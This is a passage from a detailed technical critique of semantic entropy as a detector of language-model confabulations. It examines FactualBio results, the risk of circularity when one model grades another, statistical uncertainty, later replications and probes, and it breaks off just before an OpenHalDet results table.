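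GPT-4 split the biographies into 150 claims, and the researchers agreed with every division. They labelled each claim by hand, 105 as true and 45 as false, and released the collection as FactualBio. As in the question-answering experiments, the labels record whether a claim is false, not whether the error is arbitrary.

The researchers had no access to GPT-4's token probabilities or hidden states, so they couldn't compute the standard version of semantic entropy or two of the earlier baselines, naive entropy and embedding regression. The remaining baselines were a version of P(True) and a simple self-check, in which they asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

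Discrete semantic entropy had the highest AUROC and AURAC. Farquhar and colleagues call its lead over both baselines substantial, but they plot the scores in a chart without giving the numbers in the text. Based on the counts of true and false claims, rejecting claims at random would give an AURAC of about 0.70, the share of claims that are true, and rejecting all 45 false claims first would give about 0.95.

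The comparison with P(True) is less clear at particular thresholds. Semantic entropy gave higher accuracy when the system rejected only a few claims, but P(True) was narrowly ahead once the system had rejected 20%. Rejecting 20% removes 30 claims and leaves 120, so each remaining claim accounts for about 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, and P(True)'s lead could reflect a difference of only one or two claims.

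P(True) probably lost that lead to semantic entropy at some stricter threshold. Otherwise, semantic entropy could have been more accurate only during the first 30 rejections. Because both methods start at 70% accuracy and P(True) has caught up by the thirtieth rejection, semantic entropy's AURAC advantage would then be at most about 0.01, which would hardly count as substantial.

#### How strong the baselines were

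P(True) was at a disadvantage compared with its use in the earlier experiments. The researchers could not read the exact probability of each reply, so they asked GPT-4 for a yes or no ten times and used the share of yes answers. The published prompt also lacks the solved examples used before. P(True) had seemed to improve with model size in the earlier tests, so testing a version without these limitations on GPT-4 would have been a more informative comparison.

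The self-check had a different disadvantage, because one yes-or-no answer divides the claims into only two groups. With half credit for ties, its AUROC is the average of the share of false claims it flags and the share of true claims it accepts. If GPT-4 flagged 20 of the 45 false claims and 10 of the 105 true ones, for example, the AUROC would be (0.44 + 0.90)/2, or 0.67. Asking GPT-4 several times, or asking it for a probability, would have ranked the claims more finely and might have raised the AUROC.

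Farquhar and colleagues argue that if models had good knowledge of their own errors, the self-check should have worked very well, yet the spread of answers was a better guide. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4's repeated answers contained information about its errors that a direct yes-or-no question did not bring out. It is weaker evidence that grouping by meaning was responsible. A naive baseline would have tested that, and the researchers could have made a crude one without token probabilities by counting exact matches among the short answers.

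### Choices that could change the result

#### A looser test for shared meaning

For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used DeBERTa instead of GPT-3.5 and loosened the two-way entailment rule so that two answers matched if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. They explain that the looser rule made up for DeBERTa missing slightly more entailments than the GPT models.

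The change also solves a problem caused by adding the original claim. "Verrall studied botany at McGill University" entails that he went to McGill, but a reply of "McGill" doesn't entail that he studied botany. Under the strict rule, the claim would form its own cluster for all six questions in the table, even when every new answer agreed with it. The average would rise from 0.59 to 1.00. Claims with several details would tend to score higher than simple ones, whether or not they were true.

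However, the looser rule can hide real disagreement. Suppose the claim is that a broadcaster launched a service on 1 October 1998, and the new answers are "1998", "1 October 1998" and "12 October 1998". If the claim comes first, the 12 October answer contradicts it and starts a second cluster, giving an entropy of 0.56. If "1998" comes first, every other item entails it and nothing contradicts it, so all four join one cluster and the entropy is zero. The entropy can therefore depend on the order of the items even if DeBERTa makes no mistakes.

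Farquhar and colleagues chose DeBERTa because it gave a higher AUROC on what they call the train set, but the main text doesn't describe a separate training set of biographies. If they compared entailment models on some of the same 150 claims, the final score would be somewhat too favourable. In the accompanying blog post, they strongly recommend that anyone deploying the method check how it clusters some real examples from their own use.

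#### Refusals count as maximum uncertainty

GPT-4 often declined to answer the questions, which the smaller models in the earlier experiments rarely did. Farquhar and colleagues therefore assigned the maximum entropy to any question for which more than half the answers contained "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear".

Without such a rule, refusals would look like agreement. Three replies of "unknown" would form one cluster and the original claim another, giving an entropy of 0.56, lower than the 1.04 for the question in the table where GPT-4 named three different universities. It would make little sense to treat repeated replies of "unknown" as a sign of greater certainty.

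With this rule, the detector measures explicit refusals as well as disagreement between answers. A refusal is useful evidence of missing knowledge, but a simple search for a few phrases is enough to detect it. P(True) was given the same regenerated answers but had no equivalent rule. The main text doesn't report how often the rule applied or how well semantic entropy performed without it, so it is unclear how much of its lead came from refusals.

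The list of phrases is also crude. It would miss "I have no record of that" but count a correct answer containing the word "unknown" as a refusal. Some refusals may not reflect ignorance, because the prompt includes the biography so far, and a reply of "not provided" could mean only that the answer isn't in that text.

#### Writing the questions

Farquhar and colleagues identify question writing as the main source of errors in the procedure. Some questions are poorly targeted, and the questions together can miss an obvious part of the claim. Running the prompt twice improves coverage but doesn't guarantee it.

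Vague questions, such as the one about Verrall's twenties, produce false alarms. The method can also miss a false claim when no question tests the part that is wrong. If Verrall did study botany but never attended McGill, six questions about his subject would all get consistent answers, and the false claim would score zero. Averaging can also hide the error when only one of the six questions covers the false part, because even the maximum entropy of 1.39 on that question raises the claim's average by only 0.23.

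Keeping the earlier text in the prompt clarifies the question, but it can also lead the model to repeat a mistake. If the biography has already wrongly called Verrall a graduate of McGill, the new answers may all repeat the error, making the claim look reliable. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) studies this kind of snowballing.

Gal and a different group of collaborators later revised the procedure for long text in *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling* (Li, Channing and colleagues, 2026), which uses semantic uncertainty to reject doubtful passages while a model is still writing. A third-party summary on Paper Notes, under the same title, describes three of the changes. The revised method pairs each claim with the person or thing it is about, so that questions are less ambiguous. It asks for questions with one clear expected answer, and it tells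 the model to give all valid answers when there are several. Without the last change, asking "What award did she win?" about a scientist with four awards could produce four different correct answers, which the 2024 procedure would treat as a sign of confabulation.

### How little 150 claims can settle

Farquhar and colleagues give no error bars for the biography scores in the main text. The Hanley–McNeil formula, a standard approximation, estimates the standard error of an AUROC from its value and the number of items in each group. For an AUROC of $A$, with $n_F$ false claims and $n_T$ true ones:

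$$SE(A) = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_F-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_T-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_F\,n_T}}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

The following figures come from applying this formula to the paper's 45 false and 105 true claims, and do not appear in the paper itself. For an AUROC of 0.8, the numerator is 0.16 + 1.17 + 7.40, or 8.73. Dividing by 4,725 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.043. A 95% interval would run from about 0.72 to 0.88, a range that includes both mediocre and rather good detectors.

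This standard error is probably too small, because the formula assumes that the claims are independent. Each biography contributes about seven claims, and GPT-4 may have learned much more about some people than others. If it confuses someone with a namesake, it could get the birthplace, career and education wrong together. A common adjustment multiplies the variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of claims per biography and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. The adjustment was designed for averages, so it is only a rough guide here. With $\rho = 0.1$ the standard error rises to about 0.055, and with $\rho = 0.3$ to about 0.07. Repeatedly resampling whole biographies from the released data and recalculating the AUROC each time would give a better estimate.

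Comparing two detectors is somewhat easier, because both score the same claims and some of the error cancels. If their AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is again about 0.043. A lead would need to be about 0.08 to be distinguishable from chance, before adjusting for claims from the same biography. A lead of 0.09, the size of semantic entropy's lead in the question-answering experiments, would be suggestive but not conclusive.

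A later test on FactualBio ranked the methods differently. According to Paper Notes, Li and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and reported AUROCs of 0.698 for P(True), 0.662 for "Naive SE" (apparently the 2024 procedure), 0.729 for the revised method and 0.576 for the self-check. These figures are second-hand, and the change of model alone could explain the new order. If the test used the same 150 claims, each score near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.05, so P(True)'s lead of 0.036 over the older procedure and the revised method's lead of 0.031 over P(True) could both easily be chance.

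## The commentary in Nature and the use of models to grade models

The researchers labelled the biography claims by hand, but most of the evidence for semantic entropy comes from the question-answering and arithmetic experiments, in which GPT-4 graded the answers. In a commentary published alongside the paper in *Nature*, Karin Verspoor, a computer scientist at RMIT University in Australia, questioned using models to test a method that itself relies on models. One model answers the question, a second sorts the answers by meaning, and a third grades them. The publisher's press release, reproduced in Scimex's *Could AI help us detect when AI is lying?*, quotes her as calling this "fighting fire with fire" and warning that it "does seem circular, and might be biased".

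In Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?*, Verspoor added that the paper "only covers one little corner of this space". Farquhar and colleagues would probably agree, since they describe their method as progress on part of the problem. The charge of circularity is more serious than this criticism of the paper's scope because, if it is right, the reported scores could be wrong.

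The charge could mean that GPT-3.5, which did the clustering, has the same knowledge gaps as the models that wrote the answers, and so groups those answers badly. It could also mean that GPT-4 makes grading mistakes that favour semantic entropy over the other detectors. Bad clustering would normally make semantic entropy a worse detector, while biased grading could make it look better than it is.

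### Whether the clustering model has the same gaps

Clustering the samples didn't require GPT-3.5 to be able to answer the question correctly. For example, a model that would give the wrong target for sotorasib can still classify G12C and G12D as different answers.

Missing knowledge does matter when two answers look different but mean the same thing, as with paracetamol and acetaminophen, two names for one drug. If the answering model alternates between the names and the clustering model doesn't connect them, the answers split into two clusters and cause a false alarm. The opposite mistake, merging two proteins with similar names, would hide a confabulation. Both mistakes are most likely with rare technical terms, where the answering model is also most likely to be guessing.

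Farquhar and colleagues' check against human raters is somewhat reassuring, but they don't report in the main text how often GPT-3.5 agreed with the raters. Even a high agreement rate would leave some doubt, because an average over many easy pairs could hide poor performance on the specialised terms in a dataset like BioASQ.

More recent evidence suggests that clustering is a real weakness of the method, mostly because entailment models struggle with answers of different lengths rather than because they lack knowledge. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested entailment models on 1,000 pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital of France. The average similarity score was 0.29, when it should have been close to 1. It was 0.27 for full sentences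 paired with bare reference answers like "Paris". General-purpose models for comparing sentences had the opposite problem, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to contradictory pairs that were nearly identical except for the key fact.

Hoche and colleagues then trained a model to compare answers. They sampled several answers to each question from Llama 3.1 8B and used another model, Qwen2.5-32B, to mark them right or wrong. They trained the comparison model to place two right answers to the same question close together, and a right and a wrong answer far apart. Substituting this model into semantic entropy and similar detectors improved the results in 120 of 126 tests. The best version had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method.

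This result has two limits. The diagnostic tests used DeBERTa-style entailment models, so they don't show how often a prompted GPT-3.5 makes the same mistakes. The new comparison model was also trained on another model's grades, so it may have learned that model's standard for what counts as a match. That would inflate the improvement if the model grading the test answers used a similar standard.

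Still, the improvement suggests that poor clustering usually lowers semantic entropy's score. If GPT-3.5 often split answers that belonged together, the published average of 0.790 is more likely to be too low than too high, unless GPT-4 made the same mistakes when it graded the answers.

### Whether GPT-4's grades favour semantic entropy

GPT-4 also had the datasets' reference answers to compare with, so the grades ultimately rest on those answers rather than on its own knowledge. This makes the procedure less circular than it first sounds. Farquhar and colleagues also checked the grades by hand and found that GPT-4 gave the best results of the automatic graders they tried, though again they report no agreement rate in the main text.

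A high agreement rate would not be enough to rule out bias, because it also matters which answers GPT-4 got wrong. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out how grading mistakes affect AUROC. Let $A$ be a detector's true AUROC, $a$ the share of the grader's "right" verdicts that are correct, and $b$ the share of its "wrong" verdicts that are correct. If the mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores, their equation for the measured AUROC simplifies to

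$$\hat{A} = 0.5 + (A - 0.5)(a + b - 1)$$

With $a$ and $b$ both at 0.95, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.77 and a true AUROC of 0.70 becomes 0.68. All the detectors' scores move toward 0.5 by the same proportion, so their order stays the same. Random grading mistakes would therefore have made semantic entropy's lead look slightly smaller than it was.

AUROC becomes unreliable when the grader and the detector make related mistakes. Suppose every answer in a test is right, but the grader marks the longest fifth as wrong. A detector that only counts words would then have a perfect AUROC of 1 without detecting a single error. Santilli and colleagues prove that any such shared bias distorts AUROC and can change how detectors rank.

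The clustering and grading steps in the *Nature* paper could well share a bias, because both ask a GPT model whether two answers to a question mean the same thing. In the BSkyB example, the clustering step separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and caused a false alarm. If GPT-4 were equally strict when grading and the reference answer gave the full date, it would mark "1998" as wrong, and the false alarm would count as a successful detection.

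A few mistakes of this kind could matter a lot. Suppose a detector has a true AUROC of 0.75 on a test with 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and three of the right answers have higher uncertainty scores than all the wrong ones because the clustering split them by mistake. If the grader also marks those three as wrong, the measured AUROC rises to 0.80, even though the grader still agrees with human raters on 97 of the 100 answers. This is a worst case, since all the grader's mistakes fall on the detector's worst false alarms, but the increase is more than half of semantic entropy's lead over P(True) in the main experiments.

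If the GPT models shared a bias, semantic entropy probably gained more from it than the other detectors did. Naive entropy doesn't use a GPT model. P(True) and embedding regression learned from graded examples, so they may have picked up some of GPT-4's grading tendencies, but neither used GPT-3.5 to compare answers.

The biography experiment avoids this problem because DeBERTa did the clustering and the researchers did the grading. Semantic entropy still performed best there, which is somewhat reassuring, though the test was small.

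### Whether the lead survives a change of grader

Researchers have since tested detectors with several graders. The main alternative to a model judge is a word-overlap score such as ROUGE-L, which is based on words that appear in the same order in the answer and the reference. Answers that score above a threshold are marked correct, and the rest are marked wrong.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives examples of how this fails. One question asks how many episodes are in season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy*. The reference is "24 episodes" and the model's answer is "23 episodes". Half the words match, so the ROUGE-L score is 0.5, and the wrong answer counts as correct at a threshold of 0.3. ROUGE-L also marks correct full-sentence answers wrong when the reference is very short, as F1 would with the fado answer.

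Grading by word overlap penalises long answers, and some detectors, such as those based on the probability of a whole sequence, also assign them higher uncertainty. Santilli and colleagues tested eight detectors with seven graders, using four datasets, four models of about 7 billion parameters and the sentence-length prompt from the *Nature* paper. Detectors that only counted tokens or characters did well under word-overlap graders but came last under model judges. The rankings of sequence probability, perplexity (a measure based on the average token probability) and trained classifiers also changed greatly. Santilli and colleagues don't single out semantic entropy when discussing these changes.

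To find out which graders to trust, they collected four human ratings for each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. Model judges agreed with the human ratings more closely than the other graders did. One judge was a larger Qwen model using the *Nature* paper's grading prompt, so this indirectly supports how Farquhar and colleagues graded answers. However, the raters were told to ignore their own knowledge and compare each answer only with the reference, so a wrong or outdated reference would mislead the raters and the judge in the same way.

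#### Semantic entropy under two graders

*The Illusion of Progress* gives the clearest figures for semantic entropy. It had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, with and without five solved examples in the prompt. The researchers graded the same answers twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The table shows average AUROC over the three datasets.

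| Model and prompt | Semantic entropy, ROUGE-L | Best other detector, ROUGE-L | Semantic entropy, model judge | Best other detector, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no examples | 0.751 | Answer length, 0.790 | 0.760 | Perplexity, 0.725 |
| Llama, five examples | 0.742 | Perplexity, 0.783 | 0.773 | Perplexity, 0.784 |
| Mistral, no examples | 0.782 | Answer length, 0.908 | 0.712 | Eigenscore, 0.656 |
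| Mistral, five examples | 0.750 | Answer length, 0.865 | 0.732 | Average length, 0.713 |

Eigenscore measures how much a model's hidden states vary between samples, and "average length" is the mean length of the sampled answers.

Semantic entropy came first in three of the four settings under the model judge and in none under ROUGE-L. This is more likely because ROUGE-L greatly overrated the other detectors than because model judges favour semantic entropy. Counting the words in Mistral's answers gave an AUROC of 0.908 under ROUGE-L without solved examples, but only 0.644 under the judge. Semantic entropy's average over the four settings changed much less, from 0.76 under ROUGE-L to 0.74 under the judge.

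In the same study, three people rated each of 200 Mistral answers, and the model judge agreed with them far more often than ROUGE-L did. The researchers chose the answers to focus on conflicts between the two graders, so the results don't show how often either is right in general. The appendix describes all 200 as conflicts, but that can't be quite correct, because the study reports a recall of 0.957 for both graders. If the graders had disagreed on every answer, their recalls would add up to 1.

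According to the study's abstract, simple length measures can rival complex detectors, and the introduction lists semantic entropy among those detectors. The averages under the model judge support this claim only weakly. Semantic entropy beat average answer length in all four settings, by 0.02 to 0.08. Its correlation with length was 0.44 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral, but wrong answers also tended to be longer, so a useful detector could correlate with length without simply measuring it.

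Semantic entropy loses its advantage on the study's other measure, PR-AUC, which summarises the trade-off between catching wrong answers and avoiding false alarms. Under the model judge, it scored slightly below the best detector in all four settings. But some of the PR-AUC figures look strange. Llama got about 29% of TriviaQA questions wrong without solved examples. On that dataset, a hidden-state measure called eRank had a PR-AUC of 0.760 and an AUROC of 0.660, while semantic entropy had a PR-AUC of 0.533 and an AUROC of 0.832. Such a large reversal suggests that the calculation may not have treated wrong answers as the target class for every detector. The AUROC comparison seems more trustworthy.

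#### Averaging over several judges

Model judges can disagree with each other, and the same judge can give a different verdict when asked again. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) therefore averages each detector's AUROC across several judges and prompts. It also tests how much a researcher could improve a detector's ranking by choosing the most favourable grader.

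The choice of grader made a large difference for some detectors. Perplexity ranked among the top three of 14 methods in 12.5% of the question-answering comparisons under the averaged judges, but in 44.4% under its most favourable grader. Semantic entropy, with the per-token averaging that Farquhar and colleagues used, was in the top three in 56.2% of comparisons under the averaged judges, more often than any other method, and in 66.7% under its most favourable grader. This is fairly good evidence that its strong performance in question answering doesn't depend on one particular judge.

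The ranking seems to depend on the version of semantic entropy. Without per-token averaging, it was in the top three only 12.5% of the time. Yet Ielanskyi and colleagues conclude elsewhere in the paper that this averaging is harmful in nearly every setting they considered. Their analysis also covers programming and constrained writing, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but question answering was one of those settings too.

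They also found that using a single judge could add noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.04 to a detector's measured performance, and that using four judges roughly halved this. The *Nature* paper used one grading model but averaged its results over 30 combinations of model and dataset. If the noise were independent between combinations, it would add less than 0.01 to the uncertainty of the average, but a consistent bias in GPT-4's grading would not average out.

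Other work shows mixed effects from changing how researchers run these tests. *SENECA* (2026), which compares discrete semantic entropy with newer ways of estimating entropy, reports "qualitatively indistinguishable results" with a yes-or-no model judge of correctness. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that some widely used benchmarks were built in a way that let a simple measure of text similarity detect hallucinations almost perfectly. Once the researchers controlled for this, most established detectors performed close to chance. This is a reason for caution about high scores in this field, though it isn't specific evidence against semantic entropy.

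Together, these comparisons make it unlikely that GPT-4's grading alone produced semantic entropy's lead. Ranking the detectors using human grades would test this more directly. The 450 rated answers collected by Santilli and colleagues would be enough for a rough test, since each test set in the *Nature* paper had about as many.

### What an AUROC of 0.79 means

Some of the coverage misdescribed what the method does. The press release on Scimex suggests that the method determines how true an answer is to "the provided source content", but Farquhar and colleagues deliberately withheld the source passages. Scientific American describes a chatbot that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris several times and in Rome once, and says the method could identify "Rome" as the probable confabulation. Semantic entropy would give the question a single score, which would not show which answer was wrong.

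Scientific American makes a more consequential mistake in reporting that the method distinguishes correct from incorrect answers "with about 10 percent more accuracy" than earlier methods. This presumably refers to the difference between semantic entropy's AUROC of 0.790 and the best baseline's 0.698. But AUROC isn't accuracy, and reading 0.790 as "79 percent" accuracy would be equally wrong. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks pairs of answers, whereas a user normally has just one answer and needs to know whether to trust it.

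The difference is easier to see with some illustrative arithmetic, which doesn't come from the paper. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are wrong, and the uncertainty scores of right and wrong answers follow two normal curves with the same spread. An AUROC of 0.79 puts the centres of the curves about 1.14 standard deviations apart, since

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $d$ is that distance and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the system flags the most uncertain fifth of the right answers, its threshold is 0.84 standard deviations above their average. It then catches $\Phi(1.14 - 0.84)$, or about 62%, of the wrong answers. For 100 questions, the results would be:

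| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers (30) | 18.5 | 11.5 |
| Right answers (70) | 14 | 56 |

Only about 57% of the flagged answers are wrong, and the system misses more than a third of the wrong answers. It classifies about 74 or 75 answers out of 100 correctly, compared with 70 for a system that never flags anything. Under these assumptions, no threshold would raise its accuracy above about 76%.

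By the same arithmetic, a detector with P(True)'s AUROC of 0.698 would catch about 46% of the wrong answers at the same number of false alarms, compared with 62% for semantic entropy. That's a useful gain, but switching from P(True) to semantic entropy would raise total accuracy by only about five percentage points, half of what Scientific American reported.

The value of a warning also depends on how often the model is wrong. If 10% of its answers were wrong, the same detector and threshold would still catch 62% of the wrong answers, but about three quarters of the answers it flagged would be right. Real semantic entropy scores don't follow smooth curves, because many questions have a score of exactly zero.

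## Later tests on other models, tasks and benchmarks

Semantic entropy stayed near the top in most question-answering comparisons when the grader was changed. Later studies have also changed the models, the tasks, the number of samples and the model that judges entailment, and their results vary much more. Semantic entropy scores about as well as it did in 2024 in some of these tests and barely beats guessing in others.

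Repeating the 2024 experiments is difficult partly because "semantic entropy" refers to several slightly different calculations. Researchers have to choose one before their result can count for or against the *Nature* paper.

### Two formulas and some bugs

The blog post by Farquhar and colleagues prints both the formula they used in 2023 and its replacement. The 2023 formula is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i$$

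and the 2024 formula as

$$\frac{1}{\sum p_i}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\log p_i$$

Both formulas are shorthand: they omit the minus sign that makes an entropy positive, and the post doesn't define $p_i$. The natural reading is that the 2023 formula averages over the samples, so a meaning counts each time the model produces it, while the 2024 formula counts each distinct meaning once, weighted by its probability.

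A model that answers Paris with probability 0.9 and London with probability 0.1 has a true entropy of 0.33. With ten samples, the 2023 formula gives 0.11 if none is London, 0.33 if one is, and 0.54 if two are. The 2024 formula gives 0.33 whenever both cities appear, however often each one does. Its score depends less on chance variation in the samples, which probably explains much of the improvement that Farquhar and colleagues saw.

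The two formulas don't quite agree on average here, although in theory they should. About 35% of the time, none of the ten sampled answers is London, and the 2024 formula then gives too low a score. Its average over many runs would be 0.25, or 0.21 with the rescaling that the *Nature* paper applies before taking logarithms. When the goal is to rank questions, though, a score that varies little between runs can be more useful than one that is right on average.

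This step is easy to get wrong. Kossen and colleagues describe the standard estimator with a formula that averages over the clusters, so a rare meaning counts as much as a common one. In the Paris example, this formula would give 1.20. They didn't use it in their own experiments, but someone who copied it would get quite different scores.

Software bugs involving tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, lowered the 2023 results. Those scores are therefore a poor basis for comparison, and a later study that reused the old code may have tested a weaker detector than the one in *Nature*.

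Kossen and colleagues later tried to predict semantic entropy without repeated sampling. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, researchers at Spotify looked for ways to estimate it from fewer samples. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 detectors on a much wider range of tasks.

| Study | Models | Questions | Samples | Entailment model | Version of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
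| Farquhar and colleagues, main experiments | Six, all from 2023 | Four factual sets and one of arithmetic | 10 | GPT-3.5 | Weighted by probability, and discrete |
| Kossen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B and 70B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B, Phi-3 Mini | Four factual sets | 10 | DeBERTa for short answers, GPT-3.5 for sentences | Discrete |
| *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral Small 24B | Three factual sets and one of arithmetic | 1 to 10 | DeBERTa | Discrete, and weighted by probability |
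| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and 14B, and in part Llama 3.3 70B | 17 sets, including summaries, code and tool use | 5 | RoBERTa | Weighted by probability |

None of the three ran the 2023 formula. The newest models they used, Mistral Small and Qwen3, were released in 2025.

### A partial rerun

The Spotify study comes closest to repeating the original work, because the researchers generated answers with code based on the 2024 release. They found and fixed two bugs in the code.

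One rare bug put identical answers in different meaning clusters because DeBERTa failed to classify a statement as entailing itself. This would raise the measured entropy even for a model that always gave the same answer. The main 2024 experiments used GPT-3.5 to check entailment, so the bug shouldn't have affected them.

The other bug left out the probability that an answer ends where it does. Suppose a model starts with "Paris" 90% of the time. It then stops 60% of the time, and adds ", France" before stopping the other 40%. The two complete answers have probabilities of 0.54 and 0.36. Without the stopping step, "Paris" gets 0.9 and "Paris, France" still gets 0.36, which adds up to 1.26. The discrete version doesn't use these probabilities and performed about as well as the standard version in 2024, so this bug probably did little harm to the published averages.

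The study only partly repeats the *Nature* experiments. It shares just one model with them, LLaMA 2 Chat 7B, and leaves out BioASQ. The researchers graded answers by F1, a word-overlap score that only makes sense for short phrases. Their results therefore bear mainly on the 2024 short-phrase experiments and only indirectly on the sentence-length results behind the headline average.

They collected 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions per dataset, set aside 200 questions for training and tested on the other 800. Averaging their published AUROCs over the four datasets, with five samples per question, gives:

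| Model | Discrete semantic entropy | P(True) | Likelihood of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Semantic entropy came first for all three models, and its scores are close to the 2024 average of 0.79 even with half the samples. With five samples, the discrete version scored between 0.85 and 0.87 on SVAMP, the arithmetic set, which is higher than on any of the factual sets. This result is also reassuring because the *Nature* paper's main text gives no separate figure for SVAMP.

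The size of the 0.3 lead over P(True) is less informative because that baseline performed unusually poorly. It scored below 0.5 for Llama 2 on every dataset, so reversing its verdicts would have worked slightly better. In the 2024 experiments it averaged 0.698. Something about short answers, small models or this implementation evidently made it fail.

The Mistral results allow a fairer comparison. Semantic entropy beat P(True) on all four datasets, but only by 0.02 to 0.04. The published error bars for P(True) are exactly zero, so they can't include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. With 800 questions, that uncertainty would be between 0.01 and 0.02 for each score. The lead is consistent enough to take seriously, but it is about a third of the 0.09 lead in the *Nature* paper. This result fits Farquhar and colleagues' observation that P(True) seemed to improve with model size.

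The Spotify researchers didn't test naive entropy, so their results can't show how much of semantic entropy's success came from grouping answers by meaning.

### What the method costs

Farquhar and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times the computation of a plain answer, counting both the extra samples and the comparisons between them. They compare this with the computation needed for a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, and argue that the extra reliability will often be worth "the extra pennies per query".

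The number of comparisons can grow faster than the number of samples. In the worst case, five samples require 10 comparisons and ten samples require 45. Each comparison can take two entailment checks, one in each direction, so ten samples can require up to 90 checks, though usually far fewer.

With a small entailment model, these checks take little time compared with the sampling. Li and colleagues timed the detectors on Llama 3.2 3B, using up to 100 questions from each of four datasets. Semantic entropy took 444 seconds on average. Generating the five extra answers apparently took about 435 of those seconds, since detectors that needed the same answers but hardly any further computation took that long. Clustering therefore added only about 2%. Perplexity, which needs no extra answers, took 4.5 seconds. The checks would take a larger share of the time with GPT-3.5 as the entailment model,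 because each one would be another call to a large model.

#### Using fewer samples

Sampling accounts for most of the cost, so the obvious way to save money is to draw fewer samples. For Llama 2 7B, the Spotify results for discrete semantic entropy average 0.68 with two samples, 0.73 with three, 0.77 with five and 0.78 with seven. This broadly supports the advice from Farquhar and colleagues that about five samples are enough, but the average is much lower with two or three.

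*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* proposes a way to extract more information from each sample. The method first uses the 200 training questions to estimate how many different meanings the answers to a question are likely to have. It then averages the entropy over the possible distributions of the model's probability across those meanings, giving more weight to distributions that fit the sampled answers.

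Token probabilities narrow the possibilities further. The probability of a meaning is at least the combined probability of the distinct sampled answers that express it. If a single sampled answer has a probability of 0.95, only 0.05 is left for all other meanings and the entropy must be low, but if it has a probability of 0.05, the rest could be spread over many other meanings.

Discrete semantic entropy is always zero with one sample, so it can't rank questions. The Spotify method averages 0.71 for Llama 2 with one sample and 0.76 with two, about as good as the discrete version with five. It does worse with one sample on Mistral Small, where the plain likelihood of the answer did better on three of the four datasets. It also needs some questions from the same source to estimate the number of meanings, though nobody has to mark the answers right or wrong.

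#### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen and colleagues trained classifiers, which they call probes, to predict high semantic entropy from a hidden state. A system with a trained probe doesn't need the repeated samples. The team built each probe in four steps.

1. The model answers a training question once, choosing the likeliest token each time, and the program stores a hidden state from one layer.
2. The model answers the same question ten more times at temperature 1, and the program computes discrete semantic entropy.
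3. The program chooses a threshold that divides all the entropy scores into a high group and a low group, with as little variation as possible inside each group.
4. A logistic regression learns to predict the group from the hidden state.

No step requires the correct answer, so any collection of suitable questions can be used for training. Training on 1,000 questions would require generating 10,000 extra answers, the same number that ordinary semantic entropy with ten samples requires for 1,000 user questions. After training, each score takes almost no computation, so the computation used for training is soon recovered.

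The probes predicted high semantic entropy with AUROCs between roughly 0.7 and 0.95 in the short-answer tests, depending on the model, dataset and layer. They did nearly as well with the hidden state from just before the model starts its answer, so a system could decline a question or look something up before generating any text.

Kossen and colleagues tested whether the probes had merely learned to recognise types of question. They added the source passages to TriviaQA questions, which lowered Llama 2 7B's semantic entropy. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which had been concentrated around 0.9, also fell, even though its training data included no passages. This is good evidence that the hidden state carries information about how much the answers will vary.

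However, recognising question types seems to explain some of the BioASQ results. Probes for Llama 2 7B scored very highly on this dataset, even when they used the model's early layers. Kossen and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's many yes-no questions, which a probe could learn to recognise. This weakens the BioASQ result as evidence for medical use, and neither of the other two studies includes a medical dataset.

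On unfamiliar datasets, the probes detected wrong answers less accurately than full semantic entropy, naive entropy and P(True), which all use ten samples. Kossen and colleagues say the probes "approach, but do not match" these methods. The probes' advantage over classifiers trained on correctness depended on answer length. For Llama 2 70B, it was about 0.08 with short answers and only 0.02 with sentence-length answers, although for Llama 3 70B it was 0.06 with sentence-length answers.

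Probes need access to the model's hidden states, so only the developers of most commercial models can use probes on them. Like semantic entropy, probes also miss errors that the model makes repeatedly.

### A poor result on OpenHalDet

OpenHalDet is the least favourable of these tests for semantic entropy. To compare detectors under identical conditions, Li and colleagues had every detector score the same answers, and the detectors that use repeated sampling shared the same five samples, drawn at temperature 1 as in the 2024 study. GPT-4o-mini compared each main answer with the references and marked it as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. The researchers left abstentions out of the scores.

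The table shows the average AUROC over the 17 datasets for semantic entropy and some of its rivals.

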